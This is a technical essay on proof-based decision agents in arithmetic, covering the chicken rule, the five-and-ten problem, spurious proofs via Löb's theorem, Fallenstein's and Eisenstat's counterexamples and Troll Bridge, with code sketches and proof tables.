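For the agent that tries action 2 first, A=1 is equivalent to Con(PA). PA still cannot prove its own consistency, but it can infer Con(PA) from the premise that this agent takes action 1, so the agent does not need a separate proof of consistency.

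The new order is no better in general. If we swap the two actions in the bet, so that action 2 is risky and action 1 always gives 5, the agent that tries action 2 first gets only 5, while the original agent gets 10.

The order in which the chicken rule checks the actions matters for Slepnev's agent in the same way. The rule never applies in the standard model, but it does apply in inconsistent worlds, and there the order determines the action. If Slepnev's agent checks action 2 first, it too receives 10 in the original bet. One reply in the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* says that the order does not matter because the rule can apply only if the theory is unsound, but this overlooks the inconsistent worlds.

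### Why Newcomb's problem escapes

The best-first agent behaves just as oddly in Newcomb's problem. At rank 0 it takes only the second box, because the first statement it checks, A=1 → U=1,001,000, counts as provable. At rank 1 it takes both boxes, because A=2 → U=1,001,000 is true at rank 0, where it does not take both. From rank 2 on, it takes only the second box, because A=1 → U=1,000,000 counts as provable.

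| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agent takes action 1 in the inconsistent world for a bad reason, but it still receives 1,000,000. The universe's code sets the payoff of each action independently of what PA proves, so the payoffs are the same at every rank. An inconsistent world refutes the good implication only if the action has a different result there. In the consistency bet, the result differs because the universe itself consults the oracle.

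### A bet that leaves one action undecided

In the consistency bet, PA proves exactly one utility for each action. A small change to the universe produces an action for which it proves none. Let the universe pay 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent, 10 for action 2 if PA is inconsistent, and 0 otherwise:

```
def U():
    winner = 2 if Provable("0=1") else 1
    if A() == winner:
        return 10
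    return 0
```

The best-first agent now has four questions. At rank 0 it takes action 1, as always, but action 2 is the winner there, so it receives 0. At rank 1 it takes action 2, because A=2 → U=10 is true at rank 0, but action 1 is the winner at rank 1, so it again receives 0.

At rank 2 neither action provably yields 10, because the claim is false at rank 0 for action 1 and at rank 1 for action 2. The agent then checks whether A=1 → U=0 is provable. This implication is true at ranks 0 and 1, so the agent takes action 1, expecting a utility of 0, but receives 10. The implication is therefore false at rank 2 and no longer counts as provable at rank 3. There the agent checks its last implication, A=2 → U=0, which does count as provable, so it takes action 2 and receives 0. The same happens at every higher rank.

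| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A=1 → U=10 provable? | yes | no | no | no |
| Is A=2 → U=10 provable? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is A=1 → U=0 provable? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is A=2 → U=0 provable? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is 0=1 provable? | yes | no | no | no |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The statement A=1 → U=10 is false in worlds of rank 0, and A=1 → U=0 is false in worlds of rank 2, so PA proves neither. PA is consistent in worlds of rank 2, so a world does not have to be inconsistent to rule out a proof.

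The table shows that the agent takes action 2 only at rank 1 and at ranks 3 and above, and it receives 0 at all of them, so PA proves A=2 → U=0. The agent finds this proof and acts on it, so it never reaches its default, action 1, which would have given it utility 10. This contradicts Benja Fallenstein's passing remark that in a problem like this the agent cannot prove any action-utility implication and falls back on its default action.

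Fallenstein's description still doesn't fit if the agent tries action 2 first. That agent takes actions 2, 2, 1, 1 and so on, PA proves A=1 → U=10, and the agent receives 10. The description does fit an agent that tries action 1 first but never checks the lowest utility on its list. This agent takes actions 1, 2, 1, 1 and so on, taking action 1 by default from rank 2 upwards. It receives 10 only because the default happens to be the winning action. PA still proves A=2 → U=0, since the agent takes action 2 only at rank 1 and receives 0 there.

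The original agent loses partly because of its last round of questions. A proof that an action yields the worst utility on the list is no reason to take that action, but in this universe the agent acts on such a proof and passes over an action about which PA proves nothing. Leaving out the last round would not help in the consistency bet, where the agent stops at the fourth of its six questions.

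### Could the agent assume its action as an axiom?

The trouble seems to come from the material conditional. The agent could try to avoid it by adding A=a to PA as an axiom and checking whether the enlarged theory proves U=u, instead of checking whether PA proves A=a → U=u.

The deduction theorem shows that the two tests always give the same answer. Suppose PA with the extra axiom A=a proves U=u. We can write "A=a →" in front of every line of that proof. The extra axiom becomes A=a → A=a, which is a logical truth. Each axiom of PA becomes an implication that PA proves, because PA already proves its conclusion. A line that followed from earlier lines still follows from their new versions, after a few added steps. The last line is now A=a → U=u, and PA alone proves it. In the other direction, if PA proves A=a → U=u, adding the axiom A=a lets us infer U=u at once.

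We can see the same point in terms of models. The models of PA with the extra axiom A=1 are exactly the models of PA in which the agent takes action 1. In the consistency bet, these are the inconsistent worlds, and action 1 yields 0 in all of them.

A more careful version would first check whether the extra axiom is consistent with PA. The agent would discard every action a for which PA proves that A=a is false, choose the action with the best provable result among the rest, and take its default action if it found no provable result. This check makes the agent take its default action in every universe, even though it seems sensible to discard actions that PA rules out, since they have no informative implications.

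At rank 0 PA rules out every action, so the agent discards them all and takes the default. At rank 1 the statement that the agent takes the default counts as provable, so the agent discards every other action and takes the default again, and the same happens at every higher rank. PA therefore proves that the agent takes its default, and the agent discards the alternatives because of that proof. If the default in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, the agent takes both and receives 1,000. The chicken rule prevents such a proof in the standard model, because it makes the agent take any action PA rules out.

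### Could the agent ignore the false models?

The agent acts in the standard model, where PA is consistent, but models in which PA is inconsistent can still affect its choice. This is because the agent chooses based on what it can prove from its axioms, and those axioms don't exclude such models. To ignore them, the agent would need stronger axioms that rule them out.

No list of axioms that a program can recognise singles out the standard model of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi have checked a very general form of the first incompleteness theorem in Lean. It needs no induction and only a little arithmetic: individual sums and products such as 2+3=5, the fact that different numerals name different numbers, and for each number a statement of which numbers lie below it. Every sound theory that includes this much, and whose axioms a program can recognise, leaves some true sentence unproved. By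 the completeness theorem, that sentence is false in one of the theory's models, so that model differs from the standard one even in which sentences are true.

Their version of the second theorem applies more directly to the agent. It shows that no consistent theory of this kind with a modest amount of induction proves its own consistency. An agent that searches for proofs in such a theory therefore has its own inconsistent worlds, where its theory counts as inconsistent and its oracle always answers yes. A bet on that theory's consistency blocks the proof just as the original bet does for PA.

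Taking all true sentences of arithmetic as axioms would exclude every model in which a false sentence holds. No program can list these sentences, but the agent already relies on an impossible device, so we might give it another, an oracle that reports whether a sentence is true in the standard model.

No oracle can correctly report the truth of sentences about an agent that consults it as follows. Suppose the universe always gives utility 5 and the agent's list of utilities starts with 10. The agent first asks whether A=1 → U=10 is true. If the oracle answers yes, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, so the implication is false and the answer was wrong. If the oracle answers no, the implication must be false, so the agent must take action 1. But after a no, the agent asks whether A=2 → U=10 is true. If the agent takes action 1, this implication is true because A=2 is false, so the oracle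 must answer yes, and the agent then takes action 2 instead. Both answers to the first question lead to a contradiction, as in the liar paradox. A provability oracle can consistently answer no in the same universe, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

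## Why does the agent take its rejected action only in strange worlds?

A proof-based agent can learn what an action leads to only from models of PA in which it takes that action. If no such models exist, PA proves every claim about the action's consequences, and the agent may reject the action because of a claim unrelated to the action's real payoff. This can happen even in a very simple universe.

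### The five-and-ten problem

The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. A=5 means it takes the five, and A=10 means it takes the ten.

```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5
```

The best-first agent takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen's agent records the first provable utility from each action's separate list and then compares the records. It may take the five instead if, for example, its list for taking the five starts with 5 and its list for taking the ten starts with 0.

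PA proves A=5 → U=5 from the code, so the agent records 5 for taking the five. It records 0 for taking the ten if PA proves A=10 → U=0. That seems impossible, since the code gives 10 for this action. But PA would prove it if PA proved that the agent takes the five, and Löb's theorem supplies that proof:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A=5) → □(A=10 → U=0) | A proof of A=5 refutes A=10 |
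| 2 | □(A=5 → U=5) | The universe's code and D1 |
| 3 | □(A=5) → the agent records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten | Lines 1 and 2, and the order of the lists |
| 4 | □(A=5) → A=5 | Line 3 and the agent's code |
| 5 | A=5 | Line 4 and Löb's theorem |

PA is sound, so the agent really does take the five.

Line 3 depends on the order of the lists. The agent records 0 for the ten whenever A=10 → U=0 is provable, because that is the first sentence it checks for the ten. A comment in the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that arguments of this kind confuse "PA proves the sentence" with "the agent's search finds a proof of it". Going from the first to the second does need its own justification if the agent runs a real search, but the two are the same for an agent with an oracle, so only the order of the questions matters in that case.

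The ranks give the same result. At rank 0 every sentence counts as provable, so the agent records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and takes the five. At rank 1, A=10 → U=0 counts as provable because the agent does not take the ten at rank 0, so it takes the five again. The same happens at every higher rank. The agent doesn't take the ten in any model of PA, so PA proves that taking the ten yields 0, that it yields 10 and that it yields a million. The agent records 0 only because it checks that claim first. If the list for the ten had started with 10, the agent would have taken the ten.

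### Spurious proofs

A proof of A=a → U=u is spurious if it works only because PA refutes A=a. The proof that taking the ten yields 0 is an example. It is also self-fulfilling, because it leads the agent to reject the ten, which makes the conditional true. *Embedded Agency* points out that more experience or thought would not correct the error. People can hold equally absurd beliefs about actions they reject. Someone who knows that she will take the ten might think, "If I took the five, I would have to be blind." That belief is harmless because she still takes the better bill.

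*Embedded Agency* uses a simpler agent, which takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". If PA proves P, the agent takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten. PA can prove that if P is provable in PA, then P is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. *Embedded Agency* admits that this example is a slight cheat, because the agent's code treats the two bills differently.

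Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, puts the fault in a different component, the subroutine that gives the agent its proofs. The agent takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the alternatives. The subroutine searches for a proof that the five yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. Such a proof exists by the same use of Löb's theorem, so the subroutine finds it, the agent verifies it, and the agent takes the five. An agent can therefore choose badly even if its reasoning module returns only valid proofs.

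Such a subroutine can arise by accident. Slepnev considers a universe that does a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that taking the ten yields 10 must work through this calculation, so it is long, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay short. A search that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested two ways for the agent to recognise spurious proofs and discard them. The first was to call an implication silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half or to prove its second half. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. The second was to trust only implications that follow from the universe's code without any information about the agent. This is safe, but it rules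 out proofs that the agent needs when the universe contains a disguised copy of the agent.

The trouble arises from comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) contrasts Slepnev's agents with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which the agent acts only if it has proved that its action achieves a fixed goal. Suppose the goal is a utility of at least 7. A proof that the five achieves this would lead the agent to take the five and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. The agent relies on a single implication, and acting on that implication makes the first half true. But the problem returns if the agent has a fallback action and takes another action only when it can prove that the other is better. With the ten as its fallback, it may prove that the ten yields 1, and take the five.

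### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 agent does compare actions, but first makes sure that PA cannot refute any of them. It has three steps:

1. For each action a, in a fixed order, ask whether PA proves A≠a. If it does, take a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A=a → U=u. If there is no such utility for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

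The first step is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov formulated in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves.

Slepnev proved two lemmas about this agent in Newcomb's problem, and the same proofs work for the five-and-ten problem. The first is that PA proves A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10. Both implications follow from the universe's code, whatever the agent's code is.

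The second lemma is that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved A=10 → U=0. Since it proves A=10 → U=10, and U cannot be both 0 and 10, it would then prove A≠10. The answer to at least one question in step 1 would be yes, and the agent would take an action that PA proves it does not take. PA would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible because PA is sound. The same argument rules out every other wrong utility. In step 2 the agent therefore finds utility 5 for taking the five and 10 for taking the ten, and it takes the ten.

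Only the second lemma uses soundness, and consistency would not be enough. Slepnev's post originally said that a wrong utility would make the theory inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". The theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, shows the difference. Suppose the agent uses this theory instead of PA and checks the ten first. The theory proves that it refutes A=10, since an inconsistent theory refutes everything, so it proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten. It therefore also proves A≠5. But the theory does not refute A=10, because it is consistent. The agent therefore learns that the theory does not refute A=10 but does refute A=5, and it takes the five.

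PA can prove the first lemma but not the second, because a proof that some sentence is unprovable would establish Con(PA).

### Where the agent takes the five

PA does not refute any action of Slepnev's agent, so by the completeness theorem, the agent takes each action in some model of PA. The ranks show where these models are. Suppose the agent checks the five first.

At rank 0, A≠5 counts as provable, so the chicken rule makes the agent take the five. At rank 1, A≠5 is no longer provable, because it is false at rank 0. But A≠10 is true at rank 0, so it counts as provable at rank 1, and the same rule makes the agent take the ten. From rank 2 onwards, neither sentence is provable, so the agent compares the utilities, 5 and 10, and takes the ten.

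| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A≠5 provable? | yes | no | no |
| Is A≠10 provable? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the chicken rule apply? | yes | yes | no |
| Action | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility | 5 | 10 | 10 |

If there are more actions, the agent takes the first action on its list at rank 0, the second at rank 1, and so on until it has taken every action once. Readers of Slepnev's post worked out the first two cases without ranks, showing that the rule selects the first action only if PA is inconsistent, and the second only if PA+1 is inconsistent. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, used the same division into cases to prove that two agents of this kind make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

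The agent takes the five only at rank 0, where PA supposedly proves that it does not take the five. Benja Fallenstein observed that, in general, a rejected action occurs only in models where it is provable that the agent does not take it.

We can prove this for Slepnev's agent in any universe where PA proves a utility for each action. In a model where the chicken rule does not apply, the agent finds the utility that PA proves for each action. It cannot find a second utility for the same action, because the two together would refute the action and the rule would apply. So the agent makes the same comparison as in the standard model and takes the same action. It can take a different action only in a model where the chicken rule applies, and the rule selects an action only if the action's refutation counts as provable in that model.

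The pattern does not hold in every universe. In the bet that leaves one action undecided, the best-first agent rejects action 1 in the standard model but takes it at ranks 0 and 2. At rank 2, A≠1 is not provable, because the agent takes action 1 at rank 0.

Where the pattern does hold, everything PA proves about a rejected action depends on models in which the agent takes that action after the oracle reports that it won't. This causes no error in the five-and-ten problem, since the five is worth 5 in every model. In the consistency bet, the only such models are inconsistent worlds, where the rejected action pays 0 instead of 10. The Troll Bridge problem relies on the same weakness.

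### Which search orders are safe?

An agent might not need the chicken rule if it asked its questions in a better order. Benson-Tilsen worked out which orders are good enough for the agent from the first example above, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The result assumes a universe where the utility depends only on the action and PA proves the true utility of each action.

For each action, the agent records either the true utility or the first utility on the list. If it records a wrong utility, PA proves two different utilities for the action. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and so proves every utility for it, including the first on the list, which is the one the agent records.

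So only an action's true utility and the first entry on its list matter. One action *dominates* another if both of these numbers are higher than the other's first entry. By induction on rank, the agent never takes a dominated action. If it has not taken the action at any lower rank, it records the first entry on that action's list. Whichever of the two numbers it records for the dominating action is higher, so it does not take the dominated action at this rank either.

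An action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. The following table applies this to the five-and-ten problem, with ties broken in favor of the ten.

| First entry for the five | First entry for the ten | Does the five dominate the ten? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
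| 5 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | no | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | no | 10 |

Several orders work in this universe, but an agent's designer may not know the payoffs in advance. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a designer who knows just the possible actions and utilities can guarantee the best result only by starting every list with the highest possible utility or a symbol for infinity. Suppose instead that the list for action A starts lower, and that no other list has a lower first entry. If another action B is worth slightly more than A's first entry, B dominates A, and the agent never takes A, however much A is worth.

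The proof assumes that a higher utility always exists. If the list of utilities is finite, the one exception is that the action that wins ties may start with the second-highest utility. Another action can beat this entry only if it is worth the highest utility, in which case the agent loses nothing by taking that action.

Starting with the highest utility has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA refuted an action, the agent would record the top utility for it, and would then take some action with that utility recorded. This is impossible if the top entry is the infinity symbol, because no action is worth that much, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Benson-Tilsen therefore says the corollary shows that playing chicken is the only way to win. The guarantee does not cover the consistency bet, where PA does not prove the true utility of action 1.

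### The rule inside the best-first agent

The best-first agent checks every action for the highest utility before trying lower ones, which is the order Benson-Tilsen recommends. It also resembles the goal-based agent in Fallenstein's note, because it acts on a single implication, with a goal that it lowers step by step.

The agent's behaviour in the five-and-ten problem depends on which bill it tries first. If it tries the five first, then at rank 0 it finds a proof that taking the five yields 10, so it takes the five and gets 5. At rank 1 that sentence is no longer provable, but A=10 → U=10 is, so the agent takes the ten at rank 1 and above. If it tries the ten first, it starts by checking A=10 → U=10, which PA proves, so it takes the ten at every rank.

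| Agent | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists, starting with 5 for the five and 0 for the ten | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chicken rule, checks the five first | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Chicken rule, checks the ten first | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Best-first, tries the five first | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Best-first, tries the ten first | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, PA refutes A=5 and proves that the agent takes the ten. This contradicts Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which claims that PA cannot prove of any option that the best-first agent does not select it, because the agent would select any option that PA refuted. But the agent stops at the first yes, which may be for a different option, and in that case it does not select the refuted one.

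A similar correction applies to *A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018), which proposes that the agent consider every assignment of utilities to actions that PA proves, instead of stopping at the first. The true assignment is among them, so the agent can choose a worse action only if some provable assignment rates it at least as highly as the best one. The discussion also includes the claim that such an agent can never prove what it will do, but in the five-and-ten problem it can if 10 is the highest utility considered and ties go to the ten. If the list also contains a utility of 11, the agent takes the ten at rank 0 because of the tie, then the five at rank 1, and PA can no longer prove its choice.

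### Can a stronger oracle replace the rule?

The best-first agent needs a highest utility to start from. In the 2013 discussion of the chicken rule that Karl began, another reader proposed an agent that needs neither a highest utility nor the chicken rule. It would survey all theorems of the form A=a → U≥u (action a yields utility at least u) and take the action with the highest u. If there was no highest u, it would return an error message. The survey never ends, so a provability oracle is not enough. The proposal relies on a stronger oracle, which reports the output that a program finally settles on when it can revise its output repeatedly. The reader thought this more elegant than the chicken rule, partly because it would allow infinitely many actions.

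The reply used Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves A≠a for every action a, so it also proves A=a → U≥u for every a and every u. There is no highest u, so the agent returns an error. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if PA proves the agent returns an error, then the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns an error. Since PA is sound, the agent does so in every universe, including the five-and-ten problem. The reader who had made the proposal accepted the objection and saw no way around it without the equivalent of playing chicken.

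The error message causes the failure because it lets the agent respond to refutations of all its actions without making any refutation false. A comment in the discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours nearly the same rule, which is to take the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility. This rule works in the five-and-ten problem if the utilities come from a finite list. In that case, any action that PA refutes gets the top score, as does any action that provably yields the top utility. The agent therefore takes an action with the top score and, by soundness, receives the top utility.

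### Does the rule damage the agent's self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Versions for bounded proof searches and for probabilities have their own difficulties.

The rule makes the agent's choice unprovable only in the theory that the agent uses to make it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent that checks the five first takes the ten at rank 1 and at every higher rank, so PA+1 proves that it takes the ten. For the agent that checks the ten first, PA+2 is enough to prove this. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound can therefore work out what either agent will do.

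Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, defends the rule by comparing it to the proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. In that proof, a program runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. If the predictor is always right when it answers, it must give no answer about such a program. Similarly, PA does not prove what Slepnev's agent will do. The agent needs only conditional predictions, such as "if the agent takes the ten, the utility is 10", and the rule leaves these provable. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may just mean that the event is unpredictable on its own but predictable once we assume what the agent does.

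The idea that people should not predict a choice while they are making it is older than proof-based agents. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposed a principle against circularity in choices, modelled on the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted against the logical paradoxes. It limits how far people can use predictions of their own choices when making those choices. Benson-Tilsen's corollary gives a more specific reason for such a limit, at least for an agent that can consult every consequence of its axioms. In the corollary's setting, every other search order risks missing the best action, apart from the exception for ties.

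A later post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, imagines an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, so that a brain scan can reveal that it is about to take the five. Slepnev's chicken rule does not cover this case, because it responds only to proofs from the agent's axioms. We could extend the rule so that the agent takes whichever bill the scan rules out, but then a scan could not be reliable if the agent saw the result before choosing.

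## Why is the agent certain that the good action would be bad?

In the consistency bet, PA proves A=1 → U=0, so the agent has a proof that its better action would yield 0, although it would actually yield 10. The proof is not spurious in the sense of the previous section, because PA does not refute A=1. Three problems from 2015 to 2019 show where this false confidence comes from, though people disagree about whether the agent is making a mistake.

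### A penalty for actions that PA refutes

Benja Fallenstein's 2015 problem relies on a side effect of the chicken rule. An agent that follows the rule often takes the action it rejects only in models where PA supposedly proves that it won't. A universe can therefore attach a penalty to exactly those models. In Fallenstein's universe, action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0.

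```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    if Provable("A≠1"):
        return 0
    return 10
```

(Fallenstein ranks three outcomes without giving them numbers. A misprint gives the best and worst outcomes the same formula, but the proof makes the intended one clear.)

The agent can never suffer the penalty in the standard model. If it takes action 1, then A≠1 is false, so PA does not prove it, and the agent receives 10. But the best-first agent takes action 2, because PA can reason as follows:

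| Line | Inside PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A=1 → U=0) | First assumption |
| 2 | A=1 | Second assumption |
| 3 | □(A=1 → U=10) or □(A=1 → U=5) | Line 2 and the agent's code |
| 4 | □(A≠1) | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | U=0 | Lines 2 and 4, and the universe's code |
| 6 | □(A=1 → U=0) → (A=1 → U=0) | Lines 1 to 5, with the assumptions discharged |
| 7 | A=1 → U=0 | Line 6 and Löb's theorem |

Line 3 holds because PA proves A=2 → U=5 from the code, so the search ends no later than that question. Only a yes to one of the two sentences in line 3 could have made the agent take action 1 before then. Line 4 follows because U cannot have two values at once.

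The ranks confirm the result and show that it does not depend on which action the agent tries first:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 first: action, utility | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Action 2 first: action, utility | 2, 5 | 1, 0 | 2, 5 |

In the first row, A≠1 counts as provable only at rank 0, so for this agent the problem is equivalent to the consistency bet. Trying action 2 first was enough to win 10 in the consistency bet, but it isn't in the second row. The agent again takes action 1 at rank 1, but it did not take that action at rank 0, so A≠1 counts as provable and the penalty applies.

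Fallenstein writes in one place that the agent fails even if it uses a theory stronger than PA, and in another that the proof works only for PA. We can test these claims on an agent that checks provability in PA+1, in a universe that still checks provability in PA. At ranks 0 and 1, PA+1 counts as inconsistent, so the agent's first proof search succeeds. If it tries action 1 first, it takes action 1 at both ranks and receives 0 at rank 0 and 10 at rank 1. PA+1 has no models of rank 0, so it proves A=1 → U=10, and the agent takes action 1 in the standard model and receives 10.

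If the agent tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at ranks 0 and 1. It then takes action 1 at rank 2, where A≠1 counts as provable and action 1 yields 0, and it takes action 2 from rank 3 on. So the stronger theory fixes the problem only for the agent that tries action 1 first. If the universe also checks provability in PA+1 instead of PA, both agents fail again.

### Why nothing warns the agent

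When PA proves nothing useful about an action, we can at least see that the agent lacks information. *Third-person counterfactuals* uses this to test an agent from outside. An action *leads to* a utility if PA proves that the agent gets that utility if it takes the action, and PA does not prove that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent and its universe are *fully informative* if every action leads to some utility.

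The best-first agent passes this test whenever it applies. Suppose the best utility that any action leads to is 5. Then PA doesn't prove a utility above 5 for any action. Such a proof would either mean that the action leads to more than 5 or, combined with the proof of the action's actual result, let PA prove that the agent doesn't take it. The search therefore stops at 5, with an action that leads to 5.

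The definition is useful because it sometimes gives no answer, and then we know not to expect a reliable verdict. For the program that always returns Low, PA proves that the program doesn't take either of the other two actions, so the definition assigns them no outcome. In the bet that leaves one action undecided, PA doesn't prove any particular utility for action 1. A weaker condition, *sufficiently informative*, covers agents such as the one that tries the ten first in the five-and-ten problem. PA proves that this agent doesn't take the five, but this doesn't matter because PA also proves that taking the ten yields the highest utility.

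Fallenstein's problem is fully informative because action 2 leads to 5, action 1 leads to 0, and PA refutes neither action. Under the test, taking action 2 was therefore optimal. The test gives the same result for the original consistency bet. It detects missing and contradictory information, but here PA gives exactly one answer for each action, and the answer for action 1 seems wrong.

Comparing an agent with a different program can be unfair, so we cannot conclude that the agent did badly just because a program that always returns 1 would receive 10. For any agent, we can build a universe that gives a low payoff to every program that acts as that agent does and a high payoff to every program that acts differently. A simpler program then does better than the agent, although the agent could not have helped itself by changing its action, because the universe would still have compared it with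 itself. The complaint in Fallenstein's problem is that the agent itself could apparently have received 10 by acting differently.

### A theory that vouches for itself

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015) reaches the same kind of conclusion by another route. Its universe is the consistency bet, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. The agent asks only one question:

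```
def A():
    if Provable("A=1 → U=10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

The agent only needs to check whether it can prove that action 1 pays 10. If it can't, it should take action 2, which clearly pays 5.

Let T be PA with the extra axiom "A=1 and U≠0", which says that the agent takes action 1 and does not lose the bet. Eisenstat shows that T proves its own consistency:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
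|---|---|---|
| 1 | Con(PA) | If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0 |
| 2 | □(A=1 → U=10) | A=1 and the agent's code |
| 3 | □(A=1) | Line 2: PA can verify that the search succeeds |
| 4 | □(U=10) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬□(A=1 → U=0) | Otherwise line 3 would give □(U=0), which contradicts lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Con(T) | Line 5, restated |

Line 6 restates line 5 because T is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes its extra axiom, "A=1 and U≠0", and refuting that axiom is the same as proving A=1 → U=0. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory like T that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so PA proves A=1 → U=0.

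PA does not prove the opposite, A=1 → U≠0, because that implication is false in inconsistent worlds, where this agent too takes action 1 and receives 0. PA also proves A=1 → □⊥. If we read this implication as a counterfactual, it means that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

Eisenstat finds this hard to accept, and uses the example against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that would interpret the implications this way. Intuitively, the agent would have received 10 and PA would still have been consistent. Someone less confident might give some weight to both 10 and 0. It is odd for a theory of counterfactuals to assign certainty to 0, the less plausible answer.

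### Troll Bridge

The best-known version of the problem has a story attached. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a river. It can wade through a stream, which is unpleasant but safe, or take a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the purely logical version, this means that the troll acts exactly when PA is inconsistent:

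```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if Provable("0=1"):
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

This is the consistency bet with utilities of 10, 0 and −10 in place of 10, 5 and 0. The agent asks whether crossing provably yields 10, then whether staying off the bridge does, and then asks the same two questions about 0. If every answer is no, it stays off the bridge. The proof that crossing leads to disaster goes as follows:

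| Line | Inside PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A=cross → U=−10) | First assumption |
| 2 | A=cross | Second assumption |
| 3 | □(A=cross → U=10) or □(A=cross → U=0) | Line 2 and the agent's code |
| 4 | □(A≠cross) | Lines 1 and 3 give two different utilities |
| 5 | □(A=cross → U=10) | Line 4: a refuted action implies anything |
| 6 | □□(A=cross → U=10) | Line 5 and D3 |
| 7 | □(A=cross) | Line 6: a yes to the first question makes the agent cross |
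| 8 | □⊥ | Lines 4 and 7 |
| 9 | U=−10 | Lines 2 and 8, and the universe's code |
| 10 | □(A=cross → U=−10) → (A=cross → U=−10) | Lines 1 to 9, with the assumptions discharged |
| 11 | A=cross → U=−10 | Line 10 and Löb's theorem |

Demski's write-up skips from line 4 to line 8, and readers supplied the steps in between. These steps are needed because a theory that proves the agent doesn't take an action is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent takes it.

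Another reader noticed that the write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. From a proof of X → (□Y → Y), we cannot infer X → Y. If X is □Y → Y itself, the first formula is trivial, but the second would let PA derive Y from □Y → Y for any Y. The table avoids this problem by discharging both assumptions before applying the theorem to the whole implication.

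PA also proves that staying off the bridge yields 0, so the agent stays off and receives 0. An agent that simply crossed would have received 10.

### Which details of the agent matter?

In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument seems to depend too much on the agent's code. As written, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, and Armstrong thought the strange conclusion came from this feature. The argument would apparently fail if the agent crossed by default, or if it also looked for a proof that crossing yields −10 before falling back on its default.

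Demski replied that an agent whose good sense depends on its default action is worrying in itself, because nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance. Demski also argued that the troll can adapt by blowing up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control the consistency of PA, but it would still expect disaster because of an argument that Demski considers circular.

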